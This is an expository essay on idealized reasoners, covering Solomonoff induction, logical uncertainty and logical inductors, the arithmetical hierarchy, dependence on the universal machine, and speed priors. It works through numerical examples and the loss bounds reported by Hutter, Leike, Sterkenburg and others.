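# Logical inductors, Solomonoff induction and AIXI as idealized reasoners

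## Idealized reasoners and degrees of computability

An idealized reasoner is a mathematically defined predictor or agent that shows what good reasoning would look like if computation were unlimited. None of the three described here can be usefully run in practice. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an ideal of prediction. It forecasts the next symbol of a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced the symbols so far, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that acts to maximize expected reward, using a Solomonoff-style mixture to predict how its environment will respond. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, defines logical inductors, which are an ideal of reasoning about mathematics. They assign probabilities to mathematical statements and refine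 them over time in a way that no efficient betting strategy can exploit.

Idealized reasoners are still worth studying because more computation doesn't solve every problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that unlimited computation makes chess trivial, since a machine can expand the whole game tree and pick the best move, but that predicting the stock market or babysitting a nephew stays hard. A faster computer doesn't help much with these problems without a rule for getting from past observations to expectations, and an idealized reasoner is a proposal for that rule.

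In the slides for a talk on *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe another use, which is reasoning about highly capable AI systems before anyone has built them. Without source code to read, people can still assume that a system that is good at choosing actions roughly obeys rational choice theory, and that one that is good at updating on evidence roughly obeys probability theory. The slides show a row of question marks in place of the name of a theory for systems that are good at working out their beliefs with limited resources.

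### Uncertainty about logic

Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty. A computer with an input wire and an output wire runs an algorithm that an observer knows completely. She might still be unsure of the output because a coin toss she didn't see determines the input. This is empirical uncertainty, which she can remove only by looking at the coin. But she might also be unsure because the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she hasn't done the calculation. She can reduce this logical uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything new about the world.

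A sensible person who can't calculate a particular digit of a mathematical constant would give about 10% probability to its being a 7, and would revise that figure as she worked. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, the probability of A can be at most the probability of B. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument applies to the negation, so the probability of a 7 must be zero. The laws of probability thus describe a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what she knows, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

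The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem as early as 1950. An obvious fix is to enforce the law only once somebody has proved that A implies B, and Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano have both proposed methods along these lines. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this leaves open the main question of what probability a claim should have before the proof arrives. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture but found no guidance in probability theory about how much.

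Solomonoff induction assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, one that is unsure which program is generating the data but knows what any given program prints. That is a great deal to know, and explaining how much requires some vocabulary for what machines can and cannot compute.

### Machines, programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is a simplified model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, writes a symbol, and moves one square left or right. Some runs reach a rule that tells the machine to stop, and others go on forever. A Turing machine can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can, given enough time.

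A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other by reading a description of it and carrying out its steps. The description is a program, and the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a string is a measure of how complicated the string is. A string of a million zeros has a very short program ("print 0 a million times"), whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

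The measure depends on which universal machine one picks, but changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. If a translator from machine U to machine V takes 500 bits, then a string's shortest program on V is at most 500 bits longer than its shortest program on U, because one can put the translator in front of the U program. Leike (2016) cites this result in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* when discussing how much the choice of machine matters. A difference of 500 bits is negligible for a gigabyte of data but not for a string of forty symbols.

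### Computable and lower semicomputable

A yes-or-no question is computable if one program gives the right answer in every case and then halts. A number is computable if a program can produce it to any requested precision and then halt. π is computable, and so is each of its digits, so a person is uncertain about the 87,653rd digit only because they haven't computed it yet.

Other numbers can be approximated only from one side. A number is lower semicomputable if a program produces better and better lower bounds that converge to it, without any indication of how close they are. The standard example is the Solomonoff prior M, where M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints output beginning with the string x. Random bits spell out a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a ten-bit program comes up about once in 1,024 tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in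 *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, sketch how to approach M(x) from below. Their method runs all programs in parallel (a step of the first, then a step each of the first two, then of the first three, and so on) and adds 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever an n-bit program has finished printing x.

The total never goes down, and it converges to M(x). But a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x on the next one, so we have no upper bound that would show how far the total is below M(x).

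### The halting problem and guesses that settle

This difficulty comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this correctly in every case. If some program H could, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When D is given its own text, it halts exactly if it doesn't, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

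Still, a simple procedure eventually gets every case right. It starts with the guess "does not halt" and runs the program one step at a time, keeping that guess while the program runs. If the program stops, the procedure permanently changes the guess to "halts". The number of wrong guesses is always finite, because the guess for a program that stops at step four million is wrong only until then, and the guess for a program that never stops is right from the beginning.

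The procedure gives no sign that a guess of "does not halt" is final. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, the guess "does not halt" is correct from the start, but running the program will never confirm it. A mathematician might settle this particular program by a proof, but no program can work out, for every other program, a number of steps after which the guess is safe. If one could, we could decide the halting problem by running each program for that many steps and reading off the guess, and the halting problem is undecidable.

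A question is limit-computable if some program produces guesses that converge to the right answer in this way. The program need not indicate when its guess has become final. Halting is a simple case because the guess changes at most once, and a change to "halts" is final. In general, the guesses can go back and forth. For the question "does program A halt while program B runs forever?", the guess starts at no, switches to yes if A stops, and switches back to no if B stops later. Another example is whether the number of halting programs among the first thousand is even. The guess flips each time another program stops, perhaps hundreds of times, and we generally can't tell whether another flip will follow.

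The same definition covers numbers, and Solomonoff induction gives an example. Its predicted probability that y will follow x is the ratio M(xy)/M(x). Under the procedure above, the estimates of M(xy) and M(x) can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. To use invented numbers, suppose the running totals are 1/1024 for xy and 4/1024 for x, which gives a prediction of 25%. An eight-bit program then prints x followed by something other than y. This adds 4/1024 to the total for x alone, and the prediction drops to 12.5%. Another eight-bit program prints xy, which adds 4/1024 to both totals, and the prediction rises to 5/12, or about 42%. Leike and Hutter show that these predictions converge, but an observer can't tell whether the latest one is close to the limit.

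The idea dates from 1965, when two papers on it appeared back to back in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that output an endless sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as "solved in the limit" if from some point on all the guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. He compared the result to empirical inquiry. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and end up right, but will never be sure that the latest answer is correct.

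### Three levels of the arithmetical hierarchy

Putnam also worked out exactly which questions such procedures can answer, using the arithmetical hierarchy, which later comparisons of the three ideals depend on. The hierarchy sorts questions by the alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for every") needed to state them in terms of conditions a program can check.

At the bottom are the computable questions, which need no quantifiers. "Does this program halt?" needs one, because it means "*is there* a number t such that the program has stopped after t steps?" For any particular t, a computer can check this by running the program. Questions of this form make up the level Σ⁰₁ (read "sigma-zero-one"). If the answer is yes, a search will confirm it in finite time, but if the answer is no, the search may never reveal it. Lower semicomputable numbers belong here too, since a yes to "is M(x) greater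 than 0.3?" is confirmed as soon as the running total passes 0.3.

The limit-computable questions are those that can be stated with two quantifiers in either order. If the guesses are bound to settle, the answer is yes exactly when *there is* a stage after which *every* guess is yes, and also exactly when, *for every* stage, *there is* a later one at which the guess is yes. Logicians write Δ⁰₂ for the questions that have both forms. Putnam proved that his trial-and-error procedures can answer exactly the Δ⁰₂ questions.

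The next level, Δ⁰₃, contains the questions that a machine with a halting oracle can answer in the limit, including some that an ordinary machine cannot. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers any halting question in one step. One example is whether a given program will print symbols forever. An ordinary machine could guess yes whenever a new symbol appears and no whenever the program has been silent for a while, but if the program prints forever with longer and longer pauses, these guesses never settle. No other procedure an ordinary machine can run works for every program either. A machine with a halting oracle can use the oracle to check, after each symbol, whether the program will ever print another. It guesses yes until the oracle's answer is no, so it changes its guess at most once.

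### How computable an ideal has to be

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, because Δ⁰₂ is the highest level of the hierarchy that an ordinary Turing machine can approximate. They describe a limit-computable function as one with an anytime algorithm, a program that the user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer, which will be close to the correct one if the program has run long enough. An ideal above that level has no such program, and they conclude that it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Their paper on Solomonoff induction applies the same standard to prediction, and Leike keeps it in his thesis.

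They posit this requirement and don't claim to prove it, but it seems hard to dispute as a minimum. It is a very low minimum, though, because a function can meet it even if every answer anyone will ever see from it is badly wrong. The waiting-time argument for the halting problem shows that, in general, no program can work out how long is "long enough".

Garrabrant and colleagues set a requirement that sounds stricter than limit computability. They write that a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims and refining them over time should itself be computable if it is to have any hope of being practical. This excludes an earlier proposal by Hutter and others, which Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed has no computable approximation. But the two requirements are closely related, because every limit-computable function is the limit of a computable sequence of guesses, and any computable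 method whose guesses converge has a limit-computable result. The disagreement is largely over whether the ideal should be the limit or the sequence of guesses. In Solomonoff induction, the ideal is the limit, and the guesses are only a means of approaching it. A logical inductor is the sequence itself, so its merits have to be properties of the sequence.

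## Solomonoff induction

The limit that Solomonoff induction takes as its ideal is the prior M. For a universal machine U and a string x of 0s and 1s,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p for which the output of U begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal if U has read all of it, and nothing beyond it, at the moment it prints the last symbol of x. Without this condition the sum would count one program many times over, once for each useless ending someone could attach to it. U must also be monotone, which means that it reads its program in one direction and can't erase what it has printed. That gives "the output begins with x" a clear meaning even for a program that never halts.

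Short programs contribute most to this sum, but it includes every program that fits the data, however long. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, sees in this both Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that is consistent with the observations.

M predicts without any further rule, since the probability that y follows the data x is the ratio M(xy)/M(x). Taking this ratio amounts to discarding every program whose output disagrees with x and comparing the weights of those that remain.

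### A worked example

Suppose someone has been running all programs in parallel for a while, and only three have printed anything. A 3-bit program prints 0s forever. A 5-bit program prints 0101 and keeps alternating. An 8-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 32 to 8 to 1.

All three programs begin with 0. After that 0, the probability of another 0 is 32/41, or about 78%, because only the 3-bit program continues that way. If the next symbol is a 1, the 3-bit program is ruled out. The other two both output 0 and then 1 as their third and fourth symbols. After 0101, the alternating program continues with 0 and the 8-bit program with 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/9.

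A 2-bit program that has been running without printing anything now prints 01011. Its output fits the data, so its weight of 1/4, or 64 units, should have been in the sum from the start. The probability of a 0 falls from 8/9 to 8/(8 + 1 + 64) = 8/73, or about 11%. The earlier predictions were also wrong. After the first 0, the probability of another 0 should have been 32/105, not 32/41.

The estimate could have stayed at 8/9 for a million steps before changing to 8/73, and the new value is just as open to revision. An observer can add up the weight of the silent programs to see how much the estimate could still change. But some programs stay silent forever, so this total never shrinks to zero. The observer therefore can't tell from the approximation when to stop.

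Programs that stop printing cause a smaller complication. If we add a 6-bit program (4 units) that prints 0101 and then nothing more to the stage at which 0 had probability 8/9, the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/13 and 1 with probability 1/13, and the remaining 4/13 goes to neither. M is therefore a semimeasure and not an ordinary probability distribution, because M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this is awkward for anyone who wants M to represent rational belief, because a person whose probabilities break the usual laws will accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Solomonoff's remedy was to divide M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum at each step, which restores 8/9 and 1/9 in the example.

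### M as a mixture of hypotheses

A second definition starts from hypotheses that assign probabilities, such as "each symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3". It takes a weighted average over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), with, for example, w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν.

The two definitions agree because a universal machine fed random bits first reads a code that picks out some machine T, then runs T on the bits that follow. A code of length n comes up with probability 2^-n, which acts as the weight on T, and T's output on random bits follows some semimeasure. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) gives the other half of the argument, which is that the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly those that monotone machines produce in this way, apart from a detail about the empty string. So M is a mixture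 over all of them. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the full result that universal machines and mixtures with computable weights yield the same class of priors.

Solomonoff induction averages over the lower semicomputable semimeasures rather than the seemingly more natural class of computable probability measures. No program can list exactly the computable measures, because it would have to determine which machines go on printing forever. Listing the lower semicomputable semimeasures is easy, since every monotone machine defines one. Because a program can list them, their mixture is also lower semicomputable and so belongs to the same class.

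### Error bounds

Everything good about M follows from domination. For every computable measure μ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x),

up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. The mixture form makes this obvious, because the right-hand side is one term of a sum whose other terms can't be negative.

A predictor's loss on each symbol is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for a probability of 1. M's total loss on x is −log₂ M(x), so domination means that M's total loss never exceeds μ's by more than about K(μ) bits. This bound holds on every sequence, however long, and whether or not μ is the true distribution.

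If the data come from a 100-bit program, that program alone keeps M(x) at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or more for every initial stretch x of its output. M(x) starts at 1 and at least halves whenever M gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the output. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes this kind of bound, which limits the number of errors by the complexity of the source, as tight in a certain sense.

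For random sources, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's probabilities converge to the true ones. At each step, take the difference between M's probability of a 0 and the true probability, and square it. If μ is the true measure, the expected sum of these squares over all time is at most

½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant.

With K(μ) = 100 and the constant ignored, the bound is about 35, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions are off by more than 0.1. Hutter notes that such a bound does not restrict when the bad predictions occur. They might all come early, or some might come after a billion good ones.

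The bound on squared differences leaves open how many wrong guesses M makes when it has to name the next symbol. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares the normalized version of M with an informed predictor that knows μ. Both guess whichever symbol they consider more probable. If the informed predictor expects to make E errors, the Solomonoff predictor expects to make fewer than

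E + H + √(4EH + H²),

where H is at most ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. For a fixed source this is E + O(√E), meaning that the excess grows no faster than the square root of E.

Hutter's example is a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. A player stakes $3 a round and gets $5 back for naming the right colour. Someone who knows the rule is right two times in three and makes 33 cents a round on average. Suppose the rule and the dice take 100 bits to describe. After 30,000 rounds the informed player expects 10,000 errors, and by the formula the Solomonoff player expects at most about 1,740 more (again leaving out the constant). A player with fewer than 12,000 errors makes a profit, so the Solomonoff player is ahead by then. Hutter's general estimate is that the player is in profit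 after at most about 229 rounds for each bit of K(μ).

These results are strong for a predictor that begins with no knowledge of the source, but they assume that the source is computable. Sterkenburg considers this a real assumption about the world and a hard one to evaluate, although it is much weaker than what statisticians usually assume.

### Levels of computability

Leike and Hutter located M and three variants of it in the arithmetical hierarchy. The first variant is M with Solomonoff's normalization. The second, the measure mixture, leaves out every program that prints only finitely many symbols. The third is the measure mixture rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Placing them requires one more level of the hierarchy, Π⁰₂, which contains the questions of the form "for every m, is there an n such that...?", where a program can check the condition on m and n.

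| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction after a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable (Σ⁰₁), not computable | Limit-computable (Δ⁰₂), not semicomputable |
| M, normalized | Limit-computable (Δ⁰₂), not semicomputable | Limit-computable (Δ⁰₂), not semicomputable |
| Measure mixture | Π⁰₂, not limit-computable | Δ⁰₃, not limit-computable |
| Measure mixture, normalized | Δ⁰₃, not limit-computable | Δ⁰₃, not limit-computable |

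For the measure mixture and its normalized form, Leike and Hutter proved the negative results only for certain universal machines.

The most important result for comparing M with other ideals is that its predictions are limit-computable. Normalizing M doesn't change this. The measure mixture is not limit-computable, because it depends on whether programs print forever, which an ordinary machine can't determine even in the limit.

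No method can approximate M's predictions from below, with every estimate a lower bound. Sterkenburg gives a short proof by contradiction. If such a method existed, a program could use it to build a sequence as follows. The program writes 1s, and after each one it raises the lower bounds on the probability of another 1. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so M learns it, and one of these bounds must eventually pass 1/2. The program then writes a 0, goes back to writing 1s until a bound passes 1/2 again, and repeats this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M infinitely often assigns the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2, which contradicts the error bound.

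### Why every computable predictor fails somewhere

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In 1963, Hilary Putnam objected that no computable rule can learn every computable pattern. His proof is a diagonal argument, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

For any computable predictor P, we can construct a binary sequence that P predicts no better than a coin toss would. At each step, we compute the probability P gives to the next symbol being 1, then write 0 if that probability is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. P therefore never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. Yet the sequence is perfectly regular, since a program only slightly longer than P's own can print it by running P and applying this rule.

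Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next symbol is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of symbols so far + 2). Suppose each symbol is 1 if this estimate is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then drops to 1/3, so the second is 1, which returns the estimate to 1/2 and makes the third 0. The sequence continues as 010101..., a simple alternating pattern, but Laplace's rule never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2.

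A program can calculate P's probabilities to any precision, but if one of them is exactly 1/2, no finite precision will show that it isn't slightly higher or lower. In the proof, Hutter avoids comparing them with 1/2 by calculating both symbols' probabilities to within, say, 0.1 and choosing the one with the lower estimate as the next symbol in the sequence. P then gives that symbol a probability of at most 0.6. The probability of the first n symbols is at most 0.6ⁿ, which goes to zero, so P can't dominate the measure that assigns this sequence probability 1. So no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.

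The diagonal argument doesn't apply to M because M's predictions aren't computable. There is a sequence that does the opposite of what M predicts, but it isn't computable either, so M's failure on it doesn't contradict the error bounds. This exemption holds only at the computable level, though. Hutter also uses the same argument, with a halting oracle, to show that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

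Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that Solomonoff's approach doesn't get around Putnam's argument. Although M is lower semicomputable and dominates everything in its own class, its predictions are ratios of its values, and those ratios aren't lower semicomputable. In his later paper, Sterkenburg considers the fallback position that M is the best available compromise between learning everything and being computable. He replies that if both are requirements, M meets neither properly, and the right conclusion is that there is no universal prediction method. This seems right if a method must be something someone could follow. The argument has less force against people who want M only as a standard of comparison, although Sterkenburg asks them why a plain mixture over the computable measures, which is at least a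 true probability measure, wouldn't serve just as well.

### Running the approximation to a deadline

To get a forecast from M, one has to stop the approximation at some point. One rule is to run every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ steps before predicting the nth symbol, then normalize the result. This predictor is computable, so by the diagonal argument some computable sequence defeats it forever. The same is true of any computable stopping rule, including one that allows more steps or waits until the estimates look stable, though the sequence may differ. As Sterkenburg says, the only alternative is an uncomputable stopping rule, and then a computer can't make the predictions.

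The universal guarantee holds for the limiting predictor, but not for any predictor that issues its forecasts on a computable schedule. Such a predictor may still do very well on sequences that short programs print quickly. Speed priors, which penalize running time, build on this.

It is also unclear how much guidance the advice to approximate M as well as possible gives. Two approximations with different deadlines both lack the universal guarantee, and the theory gives no way to rank them. Sterkenburg adds that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of M if the universal machine is chosen suitably, because one can design a machine on which only that predictor appears before the deadline.

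### Dependence on the universal machine

The choice of universal machine can affect the predictions. Suppose that on machine U, the programs that print ten 0s have a total weight of 1/8, and all of them go on to print another 0. Let V be a machine that reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 1, V prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal because it can run any U program with one extra bit added at the front.

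After ten 0s, a predictor based on U is certain that the next bit is 0. On V, the rogue program has weight 1/2 and the programs taken from U have a combined weight of 1/16, so V assigns probability 8/9 to the next bit being 1. Neth calls machines like V "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue if not. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, and whether green is the simpler hypothesis depends on which words, or machine instructions, one treats as basic.

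If the eleventh symbol is a 0, V's extra program is ruled out. V's remaining programs are U's programs at half their weight, and this factor of one half cancels when V computes the probability of the next symbol, so V's predictions are identical to U's from then on. V's total log loss on such a sequence is exactly one bit more than U's. In general, one machine's prior is at least 2^(−l) times another's, where l is the length of the translator between them (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*). A bad choice of machine therefore adds at most l bits to the total log loss, however long the sequence.

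That is reassuring if l is small, but l can be arbitrarily large. Someone could build V to print a million 0s before switching, so that the bad prediction comes after a million observations. For any finite record and almost any next symbol, some universal machine makes that symbol nearly certain. The error bounds still hold for that machine, but the complexity K(μ) in them depends on the machine, so a perverse choice of machine can make the bounds far too loose to be useful.

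The usual reply is that the choice of prior eventually stops mattering as data accumulate. This reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two probability measures agree on which events have probability zero, each assigns probability one to their predictions merging as both are updated on the same data. Any two normalized Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they satisfy the condition. Neth accepts this but objects that the merging is only "almost sure", and there are individual sequences on which two Solomonoff priors never come to agree. Neth also objects that long-run agreement doesn't help anyone who has to predict the next emerald today.

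Sterkenburg questions the Occam's razor explanation of why M predicts well, which credits its bias towards short programs. The same class of priors results if random inputs come from almost any other computable source instead of fair coin tosses, and in that case program length no longer fixes the weights. The proofs use domination, and he doubts that simplicity adds anything to it.

Neth's main objection is that the reply about merging doesn't fit with the usual answer to incomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability. The merging theorem doesn't apply to two measures that differ in this way. For example, suppose one predictor treats every symbol as a fair coin toss and another gives some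 initial probability to the sequence of all 0s. If only 0s ever appear, the first keeps giving the next 0 a probability of 50%, while the second's probability approaches 100%. One could require all approximations to give probability zero to the same events, but then they would all give probability zero to the same computable sequences, and none could learn those patterns from any amount of data.

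## Speed priors

A speed prior is a variant of M that gives less weight to programs that run longer, so a program that takes a long time to print can't change the estimate much. In the earlier worked example, a late 2-bit program overturned a prediction that rested mainly on a 5-bit one. Suppose the 5-bit program takes 100 steps and the 2-bit program takes a million. If we divide each weight by the running time, the weights become 1/3,200 and 1/4,000,000, so the 2-bit program barely affects the prediction. After a million steps, any program that hasn't printed yet can contribute at most a millionth of its original weight. We can therefore tell when an estimate is accurate enough to stop, which makes the prior computable.

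Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He postulated that the total prior probability of everything that the fastest method can't compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) objects that M assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A program of a few dozen bits can specify a calculation that would outlast the solar system, and M gives its output as much weight as if the program had finished immediately.

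The reasoning behind speed priors is that if a machine produces our observations, it probably has limited resources. Schmidhuber (2003) acknowledges in *The New AI* that this assumes more than Solomonoff did. Solomonoff required only that the probabilities be computable, so the source could still be random, whereas Schmidhuber assumes that a machine generates the data deterministically.

### A search in phases

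Schmidhuber defines "the fastest method" using an algorithm called FAST, which he adapted from a search procedure by Leonid Levin. FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits, and a program p of length |p| gets 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 3, for example, 1-bit programs get four steps, 2-bit programs get two and 3-bit programs get one. In phase 4, these programs all start again with twice as many steps, and 4-bit programs get one step each.

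A program that needs t steps to print x therefore first succeeds in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up to a whole number. The smallest value of that sum is the Kt complexity of x:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets Kt beside time-bounded complexity, which fixes a deadline in advance and takes the shortest program that meets it. Kt has no deadline. It counts a doubling of the running time as equivalent to one extra bit of program.

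FAST runs all programs at once and produces each computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence, up to a constant factor. A method that lists all strings in order of length goes through roughly 2ⁿ of them before it reaches a string of n 1s. FAST takes a number of steps proportional to n, because it soon finds a short program that prints 1s. The constant can be huge, though, since it roughly doubles with every extra bit in the program.

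### Weighing length against time

Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight. His prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p that print x in phase i),

summed over all phases i. The name S_Fast comes from Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, who also introduced a variant that divides each program's weight in M by its running time:

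S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

The two definitions look quite different, but S_Fast is nearly the same sum with length penalized twice. A program that prints x in phase i also prints it in every later phase. If i is the first such phase, the program contributes

2^(−|p|) · (2^(−i) + 2^(−i−1) + ...) = 2 · 2^(−|p|) · 2^(−i).

Because i is |p| + log₂ t rounded up, 2^(−i) lies between half of 2^(−|p|)/t and the whole of it. The contribution is therefore between one and two times 2^(−2|p|)/t, and up to that factor

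S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

Schmidhuber's GUESS algorithm makes the double penalty easier to see. GUESS tosses a coin until it comes up heads, then sets a limit of 2ⁱ steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then runs a universal machine within that limit. Whenever the machine needs to read another bit of program, GUESS tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A longer program is less likely to come up and has less time to finish.

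Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 10 bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million), and the other is 20 bits long and takes 2⁵ = 32 steps.

| Prior | Weight of the 10-bit program | Weight of the 20-bit program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | Favours the short program by 2¹⁰ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | Favours the fast program by 2⁵ |
| S_Fast | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | Favours the short program by 2⁵ |

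So S_Fast can favour the slower program, despite its name. An extra bit of program increases the weight under S_Kt if it more than halves the running time, but under S_Fast it has to cut the time to less than a quarter. The 20-bit program is ten bits longer and runs 2¹⁵ times faster, which is more than the 2¹⁰ needed under S_Kt but less than the 2²⁰ needed under S_Fast.

On long enough sequences, speed matters more than program length under both priors. If some program prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, then programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) eventually contribute a vanishing share of the total. The sequence may have to be very long before this happens. If a 10-bit program needs n³ steps to print n symbols and a 50-bit program needs n², the 50-bit program outweighs the shorter one only after 2⁴⁰ symbols under S_Kt and 2⁸⁰ under S_Fast.

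### Loss bounds

Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate by proving that its total weight on strings that no program can print within t steps is at most 1/t. Every program that contributes to this total takes more than t steps, so S_Kt gives it less than 1/t of its weight in M, and those weights in M add up to at most 1.

No program can print more than t symbols in t steps, so S_Kt gives all the strings of a million and one symbols together at most a millionth of the probability. The weight of any infinite sequence's initial segment falls to zero as the segment gets longer, which doesn't happen to computable sequences under M. Although S_Kt therefore rules out every infinite sequence, the decline is slow enough for it to learn to predict in the long run.

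Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. S_Kt gives those symbols a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so by the same halving argument as for M, it makes at most 100 + 2 log₂ n errors. This limit is about 120 for the first thousand symbols and 140 for the first million, while M's limit stays at 100. S_Fast's limit is 200 + 2 log₂ n, or about 240 for the first million symbols. In general, both priors make O(log n) errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

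For random sources, only S_Kt has a guarantee. The theorem covers measures μ that are estimable in polynomial time, which means that some polynomial-time program calculates the probability of any string to within a constant factor. A coin that lands heads two times in three is an example. If a predictor that knows μ expects a total loss of L on the first n symbols, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each, then the S_Kt predictor expects at most

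L + 2D + 2√(L·D), where D = O(log n).

For M, the counterpart of D is a constant. Since L can't exceed n, the extra loss grows at most like √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol goes to zero. The constant hidden in O(log n) depends on μ. Leike also shows that, on average over time, the gap between S_Kt's probabilities for the next symbol and the true ones shrinks to zero.

The proof of the loss bound uses a machine that turns coin tosses into samples from μ. The machine reads the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and it assigns each string an interval whose width is the string's probability. It prints a string once the digits show that the number lies inside that string's interval. A string of probability 2⁻⁵⁰ has a program of about 52 bits on this machine. Because the machine runs in polynomial time, S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in the length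 of x.

Because S_Fast penalizes length twice, the same argument shows only that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For n fair coin tosses, μ(x) is 2⁻ⁿ, so S_Fast(x) could be smaller by a further factor of about 2ⁿ. The resulting bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to n, and every predictor satisfies a bound like that.

This shows only that one method of proof fails, so S_Fast might still predict random sequences well. Filan and colleagues suspect that it doesn't. If the squaring carried over to single predictions, S_Fast would put the odds of heads for the coin described above at four to one, when the true odds are two to one. It would still favor heads, but with too much confidence. Leike's thesis, finished later in 2016, includes no result for S_Fast on random sources, and the question appears to still be open.

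### The cost of computing them

To estimate S_Fast(x), Filan and colleagues run FAST for k phases and sum the contributions from each phase. Later phases contribute at most 2^(−k) in total, so k only has to be large enough to make 2^(−k) small compared with S_Fast(x). For a string of 20 symbols, S_Fast(x) could be as low as about 2^(−40) (ignoring polynomial factors), which requires about 40 phases and 10¹⁴ steps. In general, the running time is exponential in the length of the string.

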